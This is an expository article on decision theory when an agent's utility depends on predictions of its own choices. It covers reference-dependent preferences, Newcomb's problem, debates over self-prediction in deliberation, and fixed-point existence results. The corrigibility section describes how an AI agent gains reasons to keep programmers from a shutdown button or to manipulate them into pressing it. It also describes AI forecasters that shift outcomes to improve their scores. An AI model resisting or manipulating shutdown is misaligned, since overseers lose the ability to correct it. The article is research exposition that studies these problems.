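# Objectives that refer to an agent's own predictions of its future behavior

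## What does it mean for an objective to refer to the agent's own predictions?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, firm or machine, should choose among the acts open to it. The standard method scores each act by its expected utility, which is the average of how much the agent wants each possible outcome, weighted by that outcome's probability if the agent performs the act. In most textbook problems, the probabilities concern things outside the agent, such as the weather or a share price. In some problems, though, one of the probabilities concerns the agent itself, so an act's expected utility depends on how likely the agent thought it was to perform that act. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied these problems, as have researchers who want to build machines that let people switch them off.

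A shopper looking at a pair of shoes is about as simple a case as there is. It comes from the economists Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, who assume that people judge what they get against what they recently expected to get, and that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. Say the shoes are worth $100 to her and cost $120. On top of the ordinary value of shoes and money, she feels each unexpected gain at face value and each unexpected loss three times over. (The figures are only illustrative.)

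Suppose she walked in expecting to buy the shoes. Buying them then brings no surprises and leaves her $20 worse off. If she went home without them, she would feel the $120 she kept as a gain of 120 and the missing shoes as a loss of 300, for a total of minus 180, so she buys. Now suppose she walked in expecting not to buy. Leaving without the shoes puts her at zero. Buying them would bring the same $20 shortfall, plus 100 for the unexpected shoes, minus 360 for the unexpected spending, for a total of minus 280, so she keeps her money. With these weights, she does whatever she expected to do at any price between $50 and $200.

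The woman's tastes and the price are the same in both cases, so what she should do depends on what she expected to do. If her expectations are accurate, they depend in turn on what she will do, which makes the reasoning circular. She can't escape this by changing her mind at the till, because in Kőszegi and Rabin's model her feelings depend on expectations she held a little earlier. For example, someone who learns five minutes ahead of time that a long-awaited $100 will not arrive still feels its absence as a loss.

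### Notation, and the demand that the prediction be correct

Suppose an agent chooses between two acts, *A* and *B*, and let *a* be the act it takes. Its self-prediction, *q*, is the probability it assigns to taking *A*. Its utility, *u(a, q)*, depends on what it does and what it expected to do. If *u* does not vary with *q*, this is a standard decision problem.

Predicting an act is different from deciding on it, even when both lead you to expect the same outcome. In *Prediction and Decision*, the philosopher Hieronymi (2026) gives the example of a tennis-style match. You might predict that you will lose, or you might decide to lose on purpose, and either way you expect to lose. The symbol *q* stands only for the prediction.

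An agent may also choose at random, with set probabilities, which makes its choice a mixed action; taking *A* for certain, or *B* for certain, is a pure one. If it takes *A* with probability *p*, its expected utility is

*p · u(A, q) + (1 − p) · u(B, q)*.

That formula contains two probabilities of the same event. One, *p*, describes what the agent does, and the other, *q*, describes what it expected to do. The self-prediction is correct when *q = p*. A value of *q* that equals *p* after the agent has responded to *q* is a self-consistent prediction, or, in mathematical terms, a fixed point of the agent's response.

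Another of Kőszegi's examples, from *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium* (2010), gives a good reason to require that the agent's predictions be correct. A diner gets 2 units of utility if she expects a light meal and eats one, 1 if she expects a rich meal and eats one, 3 if she expects a light meal but eats a rich one, and 0 if she expects a rich meal but eats a light one. If she were free to believe whatever gave her the most utility, she would expect the light meal and order the rich one every evening. The correctness requirement rules that out. Kőszegi concedes that it is a strong assumption, and that people who care about their expectations might well prefer to fool themselves. He defends it as milder than what game theorists routinely assume, since the diner has to predict only her own behavior and not other people's.

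The diner example also shows that "the best choice" has become ambiguous. Once she is at the table, the rich meal is better by 1 unit whatever she expected. So the only correct prediction is that she will eat the rich meal, and she gets 1. This is an equilibrium choice, meaning an act that is best with the self-prediction held fixed, where that prediction is also correct. If she could bind herself in advance, and her prediction matched whatever she bound herself to, she would pick the light meal and get 2. This is the commitment optimum, the choice that is best assuming the prediction matches it. Her utility function is the same before dinner and during it, so the two choices don't differ because her tastes change. They differ because her expectation is already in the past when she orders, so ordering the light meal can no longer improve it.

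### Where the self-prediction comes in

In both examples, *q* is part of the utility function. The shopper and the diner care how outcomes compare with their expectations, even if no one else knows those expectations.

An agent can also depend on its own expectations without caring about them, because other people or machines act on a prediction of what it will do. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which the predictor is right 99% of the time.

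Let *A* be taking only the opaque box. If the agent's self-prediction is accurate, and the predictor is 99% reliable whichever act the agent takes, the chance that the box is full is 0.99*q* + 0.01(1 − *q*). The agent cares about the million and uses *q* only to estimate how likely the million is to be there.

The two main schools of decision theory also disagree about Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist rates an act by what it would cause. The boxes are already filled, so nothing the agent does now can change *q*'s effect on them, and at every value of *q* taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. An evidential decision theorist rates an act by what learning of it would indicate. Learning that the agent took one box would indicate a 99% chance of the million, so that act rates $990,000. Taking both rates only $11,000, because it would indicate a 1% chance of the million plus the sure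 $1,000. The causal theorist therefore holds the prediction fixed while comparing the acts, whereas the evidential theorist lets it vary with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as a contrast between efficacy and auspiciousness. It also reports how causal theorists answer the objection that evidential theorists end up richer, which is that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality.

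In the remaining case, nobody responds to the prediction, and it matters only as evidence about how the world already is. Suppose a man is deciding whether to see a doctor, and the visit is worthwhile only if he has a hidden illness that, among its other effects, makes people inclined to avoid doctors. If he fully expects to stay at home, he has some reason to think he is ill and therefore a reason to go, but if he fully expects to go, he has some reason to think he is well, and the visit looks pointless. Whether he is ill was settled before he considered the visit, and the illness has not modelled him as Newcomb's predictor has.

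These three routes can lead to the same function *u(a, q)*, so the same notation works for all of them. The distinction still matters because a remedy that works for one may be useless for another. The diner would be better off if she could forget what she had expected, but forgetting would not help someone facing a box that a predictor had already left empty.

*Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (Hare and Hedden, 2015) uses the term Decision Dependence for the general phenomenon that a person's beliefs about how she is about to act sometimes help determine how she ought to act. This "ought" is subjective, meaning that it depends on the agent's beliefs rather than the facts. For example, a hungry guest who has no idea that the canapés are contaminated with botulism ought, in this sense, to eat them. Since this "ought" depends on the agent's beliefs, it is perhaps not so strange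 that it can depend on her beliefs about her own future actions.

### Why ordinary planning has no circle

Agents often predict their own behaviour without any circularity. A man who knows that he will finish a packet of biscuits the evening he buys it may sensibly leave the packet in the shop. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, argues that imperfect agents have a responsibility to manage themselves, which seems to require this sort of attention to the ways they are liable to go wrong. The man's prediction changes what he should do, but whether he eats the biscuits tonight depends on whether they are in the cupboard, not on what he predicted in the shop.

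When the dependence runs in one direction like this, the agent can use backward induction. It first works out what it would do at the last step in each situation it might face there, then uses those answers to decide what to do at the step before, and so on back to the present. Each forecast depends only on what the agent has already worked out.

Kőszegi explains that the method fails for problems like the diner's because what she will want later depends on what she expects now, and that expectation, if correct, depends on what she will do later. She can't start from the last step, because solving it requires knowing what she expects at the first. His solution is to look for a plan and an expectation that fit each other, which he calls a personal equilibrium. When utility does not depend on expectations, personal equilibrium gives the same result as working backward in the ordinary way. The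 circular problems are therefore an extension of ordinary planning, and an agent that handles them properly should plan as usual when there is no circularity.

### An agreeing case and an opposing case

Two small examples with made-up numbers are enough to show most of what can happen. In the agreeing case, expecting an act makes that act more attractive:

*u(A, q) = 2q* and *u(B, q) = 1 − q*.

In the opposing case the two formulas change places, and expecting an act makes the other one more attractive:

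*u(A, q) = 1 − q* and *u(B, q) = 2q*.

The table gives the utilities at the two extremes, where the agent is certain of what it will do.

| | Agent is sure it will take *A* (*q* = 1) | Agent is sure it will take *B* (*q* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing case | *A* gives 2, *B* gives 0 | *A* gives 0, *B* gives 1 |
| Opposing case | *A* gives 0, *B* gives 2 | *A* gives 1, *B* gives 0 |

The shopper is in an agreeing case. So is a person in another of Kőszegi's illustrations, who expects little from life and becomes listless. She finds studying and exercise too much effort, and so gets the life she expected. Had she been hopeful, she would have had the energy to prove herself right. The difficulty in these cases is that more than one prediction would come true, and they are not equally good.

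*Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2020) describes a game in which one player is in an opposing case, like the man with the possible illness. The first player can end the game, which leaves the second with 5, or let her decide. She can then take 9 and leave him 1, or give him 9 and keep 1. She likes to repay both kindness and unkindness in kind. If he let her decide believing that she would take, he meant her to have 9 instead of 5, which was kind, so she wants to give. If he believed that she would give, he meant her to have 1 instead of 5, which was unkind, so she wants to take. If she cares enough about repaying him, she therefore wants to do whatever he did not expect. If he can also foresee her plan, she will want to abandon any definite plan she makes. For example, once she settles on taking, he expects it, and giving becomes the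 better act. The opposing case in the table has the same structure, and only a mixed action gives it a self-consistent prediction.

### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

In AI research, questions about self-prediction come up in work on corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept correction or shutdown without resisting. Almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to resist, because it will usually achieve more of that goal if it keeps running with the goal unchanged. For this reason, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the notion in *Corrigibility* (2015). They ask that a corrigible system tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, not deceive or manipulate them, tend to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

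The shutdown problem is a small version of this. The task is to design a useful agent that obeys a shutdown button and doesn't try to prevent or cause the button to be pressed. Soares and colleagues add that any agents it builds should also obey the button.

The model has three steps. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. To evaluate its first action, the agent must predict its second, both if they press the button and if they don't. Suppose it expects 10 units of utility if it keeps working and 3 if it shuts down. Then it has a reason to keep people away from the button, even if its work suffers somewhat. If it expects more utility from shutting down, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by alarming the programmers on purpose. Adding a correction to the agent's utility could make the two prospects equal, but whoever sets the correction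 has to know how much utility the agent expects in each case, and that depends on what it expects itself to do.

So far the agent is in the same position as the man with the biscuits. Its second act depends on its first act and on the button, both of which are in the past by then, so it can reason backward without trouble. The reasoning could become circular if the forecast becomes part of the objective that the agent's later choice is supposed to maximise, which would put the agent in the diner's position. It could also become circular if the programmers decide whether to press the button by predicting what the agent will do next, in which case the agent faces something much closer to Newcomb's predictor.

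## Can an agent predict its own choice while it is still choosing?

Some philosophers deny that an agent can have a usable prediction of its own act while it is still deciding whether to perform it. If they are right, the agent has no value of *q* to use in *u(a, q)* when it needs to compare its options.

The slogan for this view, "deliberation crowds out prediction", comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi. Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?* distinguishes a weak and a strong form of it. The weak thesis is that a person choosing among several options is not certain, for any of them, that she will take it or that she won't. The strong thesis is that she assigns no probabilities at all to taking them. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends both, after adjusting the weak one. For him, each option must remain a serious possibility for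 her, meaning that nothing she fully believes rules it out. Wolfgang Spohn, who argued for the strong thesis in 1977, thought almost anyone would find it absurd to assign probabilities to things one can bring about as one pleases.

Both men allow other people to predict what she will do. Levi doesn't call her incoherent for assigning probabilities to her own options, but he calls those probabilities a useless epiphenomenon because he thinks she must not use them to calculate expected utilities. For the shopper or Newcomb's agent, that restriction is about as bad as incoherence, since *q* is used only to calculate expected utilities.

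### The argument from bets

A common way to measure how strongly you believe something is to ask what bets you would accept. Suppose a bet pays $200 if it rains, and you would be equally willing to buy or sell it for $90. Your betting rate for rain is then 90/200, or 0.45, and on this approach that is also your probability of rain. The method works because buying the bet doesn't affect the weather.

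In an example from Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, a diner is choosing between red and white wine. Suppose red is worth 10 to her and white 6, in the same units as the bets she is offered. One bet costs 10 and pays 15 if she orders white. She should accept it and order white, because she would end up with 11 instead of the 10 she would get from red. Another bet costs 4 and pays 6 if she orders white. She should turn it down, because accepting it and ordering white would bring her only 8. The price is two thirds of the payout both times, but her choice depends on whether the net gain, 5 in the first case and 2 in the second, makes up for the 4 units by which she prefers red. Rabinowicz uses these prices to reconstruct Spohn's argument. There is no ratio of price to payout at which she starts to accept, so she has no betting rate for ordering white. If probabilities are betting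 rates, she has no probability for it either.

Levi's version concerns the wine she prefers. Suppose a bet costs 4 and pays 5 if she orders red. She chooses the wine and whether to bet in a single decision, so she has four options.

| | Takes the bet | Declines the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Orders red | 11 | 10 |
| Orders white | 2 | 6 |

She does best to take the bet and order red, and no other combination is better at any price up to 5. She would therefore pay the full payout for the bet, which makes her betting rate 1. If that rate is also her probability, she is certain that she will order red. By the weak thesis, an option she is certain not to take is not available to her, so red is her only option. The same reasoning applies to any choice, so the principles of rational choice have nothing to rule out. Levi sees no contradiction in that, but he thinks such principles should at least sometimes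 narrow down a person's options, so he gives up the probabilities.

### Where the critics break the argument

Rabinowicz first disputes the price, arguing that Levi has shown only that the diner would pay 5 for the bet together with ordering red. If she has any doubt that she would order red after taking the bet, she has good reason not to pay 5 for a bet that can never return more than 5. Similarly, a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if he might fail to swerve. Levi replies that his example leaves no room for this doubt, because if taking the bet and ordering red is one of the diner's options, she can do both simply by choosing to.

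That reply seems fair, and Rabinowicz's conclusion does not depend on this point. He concedes that if probabilities simply are betting rates, a deliberator has no probabilities for her own options, but he concludes that probabilities are not always betting rates.

Hájek rejects the same premise. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. If someone promised him a million dollars for falling asleep, his confidence would drop sharply, and he imagines still being awake at 5 a.m. The bet would change the confidence it was supposed to measure, but that hardly shows he had none beforehand. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, generalize the point. The belief that guides someone's betting takes into account what the bet itself might change, so it can differ from her belief without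 a bet. The philosopher James Joyce, quoted in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019), also says that the probabilities of one's own acts are difficult to measure but not incoherent.

Rabinowicz describes a wager that would measure an agent's probabilities for her own choices. A diner agrees to a bet that she will order red, at a set price, before she knows whether she will be the bet's buyer or its seller. Agreeing gives her no new reason to order red or to avoid it. If she judges the deal by whichever side is worse for her, she will accept only when the price equals her probability of ordering red times the payout. With a probability of 0.6 and a payout of 5, she would accept only a price of 3. Rabinowicz admits that people rarely know so little about which side they will be on. Still, the wager shows that her probability could have some connection to betting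 even though ordinary bets can't reveal it.

Levi says he always meant his argument to assume that probabilities match betting rates. The critics reject that assumption, and without it the argument does not show that a deliberator lacks a prediction of its own choice.

Hájek also denies that a rational person must be certain that she will choose rationally. Even if she is certain, she may need time to work out which option is rational, and several options remain open until she does. He also points out that someone who is certain she will order red is still able to order white. Levi can reply that by "available" he means compatible with what she fully believes. But in that sense, having only one available option is not alarming, because she could still take the others.

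### Whether the probability has any use

Spohn had a simpler argument that does not depend on bets. A person does whatever she likes best, no matter how probable she thinks it is that she will do it. Since the probabilities of her acts play no part in her decision, there is no reason to suppose that she assigns any.

For the wine, this seems right. But it assumes that how much she likes an act does not depend on how likely she is to perform it, which is false in the circular cases. For example, when the man who may have the hidden illness leans towards either act, that gives him a reason for the other. Rabinowicz gives this kind of instability as one reason to keep act probabilities, since they help explain why someone goes back and forth. He adds that they can save effort, because an unattractive option that you are unlikely to choose does not deserve much thought.

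The strong thesis also restricts what an agent can believe about things other than its own acts. In the 99% version of Newcomb's problem, for example, an agent who puts the chance of a full box at 25.5% is committed to a 25% chance of taking that box alone. To avoid predicting its own choice, the agent must have no opinion about whether the box is full, even though the predictor has already filled it or left it empty. Levi accepts consequences like this and says that situations requiring such probabilities are not proper decision problems.

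In Newcomb's problem, both evidential and causal theorists can decide without assigning probabilities to their own acts. The evidential theorist needs only the probability of a full box given each act, and Rabinowicz points out that someone could have those conditional probabilities without having probabilities for the acts themselves. For the causal theorist, taking both boxes comes out ahead whatever *q* is. But a causal theorist in the position of the man who may be ill needs a probability that he is ill, and on Levi's view he can't have one while he is deciding.

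### What survives of the thesis

Liu and Price argue that much of the dispute is about what "degree of belief" means. Frank Ramsey's 1926 theory defines a degree of belief as a disposition to bet, and they agree that nobody has one, in that sense, about an act she is currently choosing. On a looser definition, she trivially can have one. For example, she might carry a phone that predicts her choices, and we could count its estimates as hers.

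In a companion paper, *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) respond to Hájek's complaint that the diner's probabilities would have to vanish when she started deliberating and reappear when she finished. They answer that any system that takes time to update has gaps of this kind. Suppose a detective is 75% sure that the butler did it until she discovers new evidence at lunch, which she spends the afternoon thinking over. It would be misleading to report that afternoon that she is 75% sure, and there is no new figure to report yet.

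This does not explain why the diner's own choice should be a special case. Hájek finds it odd that an onlooker may assign a probability to her order while she, who knows more about her own inclinations, may not. Liu and Price answer with an idea from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you consider the weather rather than your own mind. Similarly, if someone asks what you are about to do, you consider what to do. Liu and Price imagine a guesthouse owner who asks whether you will have toast today and whether you expect to order it tomorrow. You answer the first question by deciding and the second by predicting. If the second question were also about today, she would in effect be asking the same thing twice.

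On this reading, the thesis is mainly about which evidence a deliberator should use. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, similarly describes it as the view that it is irrational to consider evidence about what you are likely to do. Joyce accepts something close to this. Liu and Price quote him as saying that a deliberator may legitimately ignore such evidence, and that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". They therefore think Joyce and Levi disagree less than Joyce supposes.

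But "always" is too strong for the shopper, whose expectation of buying the shoes counts in favour of buying them. Joyce allows some exceptions in his later lecture slides, *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009). He says that a person should use information about what she is likely to do if it bears on what her acts would cause. She should act only once her probabilities and preferences have stopped changing each other, a condition he connects with ratifiability.

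### Intentions that make themselves true

David Velleman holds that an intention is a kind of prediction. Holton explains in *Free Will XV* that, for Velleman, to intend to do something is to believe that you will do it as a result of that very belief. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* (Fernandes 2016) gives the example of Tamsin, who can't decide whether to go to bed or stay up reading. Velleman supposes that she also has a standing desire, perhaps unconscious, to know what she is doing, which gives her some motivation to do whatever she expects to do. If she comes to believe that she will stay up, this may be enough to keep her up, and a belief that she will go to bed could likewise get her to go.

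Either belief about what she will do would be true if the agent formed it, so Velleman concludes that she may adopt whichever she likes. He calls this epistemic freedom and thinks people mistake it for an open future. He says an agent keeps this freedom even when she has conclusive evidence about what will happen. For example, a doctor might announce where a nurse will take a patient, knowing that she will follow whatever he says. Even if he already knows where the patient will end up, he would have been correct if he had named somewhere else, because the nurse would have taken the patient there instead. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, similarly holds that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions.

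The obvious worry about this view is that the evidence does not determine which belief Tamsin should form, so she forms the one she would like to be true. In most other contexts, that would be wishful thinking. According to Liu and Price, Joyce replies that a self-fulfilling belief supplies its own evidence, so her confidence never exceeds what the evidence supports. Fernandes objects that this justifies Tamsin in holding the belief once she has it, but not in forming it. She also argues that Velleman has to assume an unexplained ability to believe things at will, which is at least as puzzling as the feeling of freedom he set out to explain. Her own explanation is that Tamsin feels free partly because nothing she believes settles what she will do. This is close to Levi's weak thesis, but Fernandes rejects the strong thesis and allows Tamsin to assign probabilities to her decisions.

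Epistemic freedom also requires an agreeing case. In an opposing case, neither belief is safe unless the desire to do what you expect is very strong. Even in an agreeing case, Tamsin cannot decide which belief to adopt by asking which would come true, because both would.

### Predicting later choices

Levi's restriction applies only to the choice a person is making now. In a passage that Rabinowicz quotes, Levi says that someone choosing between two acts may well assign probabilities to what she will choose later, after each act. She can regard her later choices much as she regards other people's. Ramsey and Joyce make the same exception.

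The betting argument may not entitle Levi to this exception. If you bet today that you will order toast tomorrow, you will have an extra reason to order it, so the bet interferes with a later choice just as it does with a present one. Rabinowicz therefore objects that a version of Spohn's argument, if it worked, would rule out predictions of later choices too. One reply is to imagine that you forget the bet as soon as you make it, which is possible only if the choice comes later. Spohn seems to have considered accepting that predictions of later choices are ruled out as well.

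Levi also can't allow you an overall probability for a later act if what you do now affects how likely that act is. The overall probability would imply a probability for your present act, by the same arithmetic as with the opaque box. He can still allow a separate forecast of the later act for each thing you might do now.

Most shutdown proposals, including the three-step model, need only these conditional forecasts. Levi's objection matters if the programmers decide whether to press the button by predicting the agent's current choice. An agent that follows causal decision theory may then need an overall probability that the programmers will press it, and so a probability for its own current choice.

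## When is there a self-prediction that comes true?

Even if an agent can assign probabilities to the options it is choosing among, every assignment might be wrong, because making any prediction would lead it to do something else. Mathematicians and economists have found fairly general conditions under which at least one assignment is correct. The agreeing and opposing cases are small enough to solve by hand, and they illustrate most of the general theory.

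### Solving the two cases

In the agreeing case, *A* is worth 2*q* and *B* is worth 1 − *q*, so *A* is better whenever *q* is above 1/3. An agent that gives *A* a probability above 1/3 is therefore certain to take *A*, and one that gives it a probability below 1/3 is certain to take *B*. So the predictions *q* = 1 and *q* = 0 both come true, with utilities of 2 and 1 respectively.

At exactly *q* = 1/3, both acts are worth 2/3. The agent loses nothing by choosing at random with any odds, and if it takes *A* with probability 1/3, its prediction is correct. This solution is fragile because if *q* rises to 0.34, *A* becomes strictly better and the agent no longer has a reason to choose at random.

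In the opposing case, *A* is worth 1 − *q* and *B* is worth 2*q*, so *A* is better only when *q* is below 1/3. An agent that is sure it will take *A* takes *B*, and vice versa. The only prediction that can come true is *q* = 1/3, where both acts are again worth 2/3. A small error in the prediction tends to correct itself here, since an agent that thinks *A* slightly too likely has a reason to take *B*.

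At *q* = 1/3, the agent is indifferent between all mixes, so its preferences don't determine the proportion in which it mixes. The requirement that the prediction be correct does.

### Why a solution usually exists

The agent's best-response correspondence maps each prediction *q* to the set of mixed actions that are best when *q* is held fixed. In the opposing case, the best probability *p* of taking *A* is 1 when *q* is below 1/3 and 0 when *q* is above it, and at 1/3 every *p* is best. On a graph with *q* on the horizontal axis and *p* on the vertical axis, this is a single step down, with a vertical segment at *q* = 1/3. Correct predictions lie on the diagonal where *p* = *q*, and an unbroken line from the top left corner to the bottom right must cross that diagonal.

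Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this observation to more dimensions. If a continuous function maps every point of a closed, bounded and convex region to a point in that region, it maps at least one point to itself. (A region is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points.) But a best response is often not a continuous function, because the agent switches abruptly from one act to another and has many best responses at the switch. Kakutani's theorem covers rules that assign a set of points to each point, provided that each set is nonempty and convex and the graph of the rule includes its boundary.

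An agent with finitely many options meets these conditions if it can mix them and *u* is continuous in *q*:

- With *n* options, *q* becomes a list of *n* probabilities that add up to 1. These lists form a closed, bounded, convex region, which for three options is a triangle.
- Among finitely many options, at least one is best, so the set of best responses is never empty. An agent that had to name the largest number it could would have no best response, whatever it predicted.
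- If two mixed actions tie for best, so does any mixture of them, because an agent's expected utility is just an average over its acts. This makes each set of best responses convex.
- If an act stays best as the prediction moves towards some limit, it is also best at the limit. Continuity ensures this, because the utilities can't suddenly change places when the prediction arrives. The graph therefore has no missing edges.

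It follows that some mixed action is a best response to the correct prediction of itself, which makes it an equilibrium choice. Kőszegi proves in this way that a personal equilibrium exists, using a version of Kakutani's theorem that also covers infinitely many possible outcomes. The proof does not show how to find an equilibrium, and there may be many.

### How existence can fail

If the agent in the opposing case can take only pure actions, it has no self-consistent prediction. On the graph, the vertical part of the step is missing, so the line jumps across the diagonal without touching it.

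Kőszegi gives a richer example about an athlete recovering from knee surgery. The table gives the athlete's utility for each combination of what she expects to do and what she does.

| | Uses a trainer | Trains hard alone | Does not train | Trains half-heartedly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects to use a trainer | 12 | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Expects to train hard alone | 14 | 16 | 15 | 17 |
| Expects not to train | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
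| Expects to train half-heartedly | 10 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

Suppose no trainer is available. If she expects to train hard, she slacks off, and if she expects to slack off, she doesn't train at all. The only pure plan she can correctly predict is not training, which is worth 4. Now suppose she can hire a trainer but can't train half-heartedly. If she expected to do nothing, she would hire the trainer, and if she expected to hire the trainer, she would want to train hard alone. Training hard alone is now the only pure plan she can correctly predict, and it is worth 16. She never uses the trainer, but because she could, a prediction that she won't train no longer comes true. With all four options, whichever act she expects, she does a different one, so she can correctly predict only a mixed plan.

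Mixing doesn't help if utility jumps as the prediction changes. Suppose *B* is always worth 1/2, while *A* is worth 1 if *q*, the predicted probability of *A*, is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. If *q* is below 1/2, the agent takes *A* for certain, so the correct prediction would have been 1; otherwise it takes *B* for certain, so the correct prediction would have been 0. The agent is never indifferent between the two, so it is never willing to mix. A predictor that turns its estimate into a yes or no can create a jump like this, as can a program that forecasts its own output and then does the opposite.

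Smoothing out the jump restores a solution. If the value of *A* falls steadily from 1 to 0 as *q* rises from 0.49 to 0.51, then both acts are worth 1/2 at *q* = 0.5, and an even mix is self-consistent.

Jumps are also harmless if the agent's response never moves against the prediction. Suppose *A* were worth 1 only when the agent thought it at least as likely as *B*. Then both *q* = 0 and *q* = 1 would come true. An upward jump can't carry the response from above the diagonal to below it. More generally, the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees a self-consistent prediction in any purely agreeing case, even if the agent cannot mix and its utility jumps. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, describes replacing Brouwer's theorem with this one as trading continuity for monotonicity.

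### Public forecasts and the papers of 1954

Economists first used this kind of argument for public forecasts. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern claimed that correct public forecasts of economic events were impossible, because people would act on a forecast and so change the events it predicted. If the forecaster adjusted the forecast to allow for their reaction, they would react to the adjusted forecast too. Karl Popper later called a prediction's influence on the event it predicts the "Oedipus effect".

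Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) and Herbert Simon's paper on election forecasts from the same year used Brouwer's theorem to answer the impossibility claim. In a hypothetical election, a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters favor the underdog, so she loses a quarter of a point for every point by which a published forecast puts her above 50%. A forecast of 60% gives her 57.5%, and a corrected forecast of 57.5% gives her a little over 58%, so both are wrong. But if the pollster publishes 58%, she loses exactly two points and gets 58%.

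The corrections in this example converge on the right forecast, but corrections don't always converge. If she lost two points for each point of her published lead, a forecast of 60% would give her 40%, correcting it to 40% would give her 80%, and correcting it to 80% would give her 0%. A forecast of 53⅓% would still come true. So Morgenstern's regress is a problem for someone who looks for the forecast by trial and error, but it doesn't show that no correct forecast exists.

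Votes come in whole numbers, so the result can't vary continuously with the published forecast. If voters differ in which forecast would change their minds, the result changes in tiny steps, and some forecast will be right to within about a vote. But if a large bloc switches at the same forecast, the result may jump so that no forecast the pollster could publish would be right.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, later found limits in markets as well. In a model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) concludes more optimistically that an efficient method can always predict social events accurately, however the predictions influence them. Its standard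 of accuracy, called outcome indistinguishability, requires that a set of statistical tests cannot distinguish the forecaster's probabilities from what actually happens. That is less demanding than requiring each announced number to match its own consequences exactly, so the two results can both be true.

An agent that predicts its own choice is both the pollster and the electorate. Its advantage over a pollster is that it may know how it would respond to each forecast. But people usually respond to polls gradually, whereas an agent that always takes the better act switches all at once, so it matters a lot whether the agent can randomize between acts.

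### Equilibrium choice and commitment optimum

In the opposing case, the equilibrium choice is worth 2/3. The agent could do better if it could bind itself in advance to a mix and have the prediction match. Its utility from binding itself to take *A* with probability *p* would be

*V(p) = p · u(A, p) + (1 − p) · u(B, p)*,

which in this case comes to 3*p*(1 − *p*). That is highest at *p* = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. The even mix is the commitment optimum, but it isn't an equilibrium choice. Once the prediction is fixed at 1/2, *B* is worth 1 and *A* only 1/2, so an agent that was still free to choose would take *B* for certain. If it could foresee that, it would not have predicted an even mix.

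| | Agreeing case | Opposing case |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that come true | *q* = 0, 1/3 and 1 | *q* = 1/3 |
| Utility at each | 1, 2/3 and 2 | 2/3 |
| Commitment optimum | *A* for certain | An even mix |
| Utility at the optimum | 2 | 3/4 |

A little calculus shows where the difference comes from. When *p* rises slightly, *V* changes at the rate

*[u(A, p) − u(B, p)] + [p · u′(A, p) + (1 − p) · u′(B, p)]*,

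where *u′* is the rate at which an act's utility changes with the prediction. The first bracket is the direct benefit of taking *A* more often. The second is the benefit of having expected to. An agent that holds the prediction fixed counts only the first bracket and mixes where it is zero, while an agent choosing a commitment counts both. In the opposing case at *p* = 1/3, the first bracket is zero and the second is 1, so a slightly higher *p* would help if the prediction rose with it. At *p* = 1/2 the brackets are −1/2 and 1/2, and they cancel.

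The commitment optimum is never worse than an equilibrium choice, because the agent could have committed to any equilibrium choice. In the agreeing case, the two coincide if the agent ends up at the best of its three fixed points. Kőszegi gives a general condition under which at least one equilibrium achieves the optimum: whenever the agent would want to depart from what it expected, it would have done better to expect the departure and carry it out. The opposing case violates this condition, because an agent that expected an even mix would want to take *B*, but expecting *B* and taking it is worth nothing.

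An agent that can't commit may even lose by gaining an option. In Newcomb's problem, someone who could take only the opaque box would almost certainly find a million dollars in it. If he can also take the extra $1,000, a predictor who expects him to do so will have left the opaque box empty. Geanakoplos (1996) analyses the problem this way in *The Hangman's Paradox and Newcomb's Paradox as Psychological Games* and finds the same pattern in the story of a hangman whose freedom to change his mind hurts him because it changes what the prisoner expects.

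The two solutions also differ for forecasters who care about their scores. Suppose a forecaster pays a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the probability he reports and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If his report doesn't influence the event, he does best to report what he believes. But suppose reporting *x* makes the event's probability 0.1 + 0.8*x*. Reporting 0.5 is then correct, with an expected penalty of 0.25. Reporting 1 is incorrect, since the event's probability is only 0.9, but the expected penalty falls to 0.1 because the event has become much easier to forecast.

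*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* considers an AI system in the forecaster's position. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson examine a remedy in which the training procedure treats the event's probability as a constant when it adjusts the report. In this example, only a report of 0.5 needs no further adjustment. The remedy replaces the commitment optimum with an equilibrium choice, which here scores worse but gives the event's actual probability.

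### Psychological games

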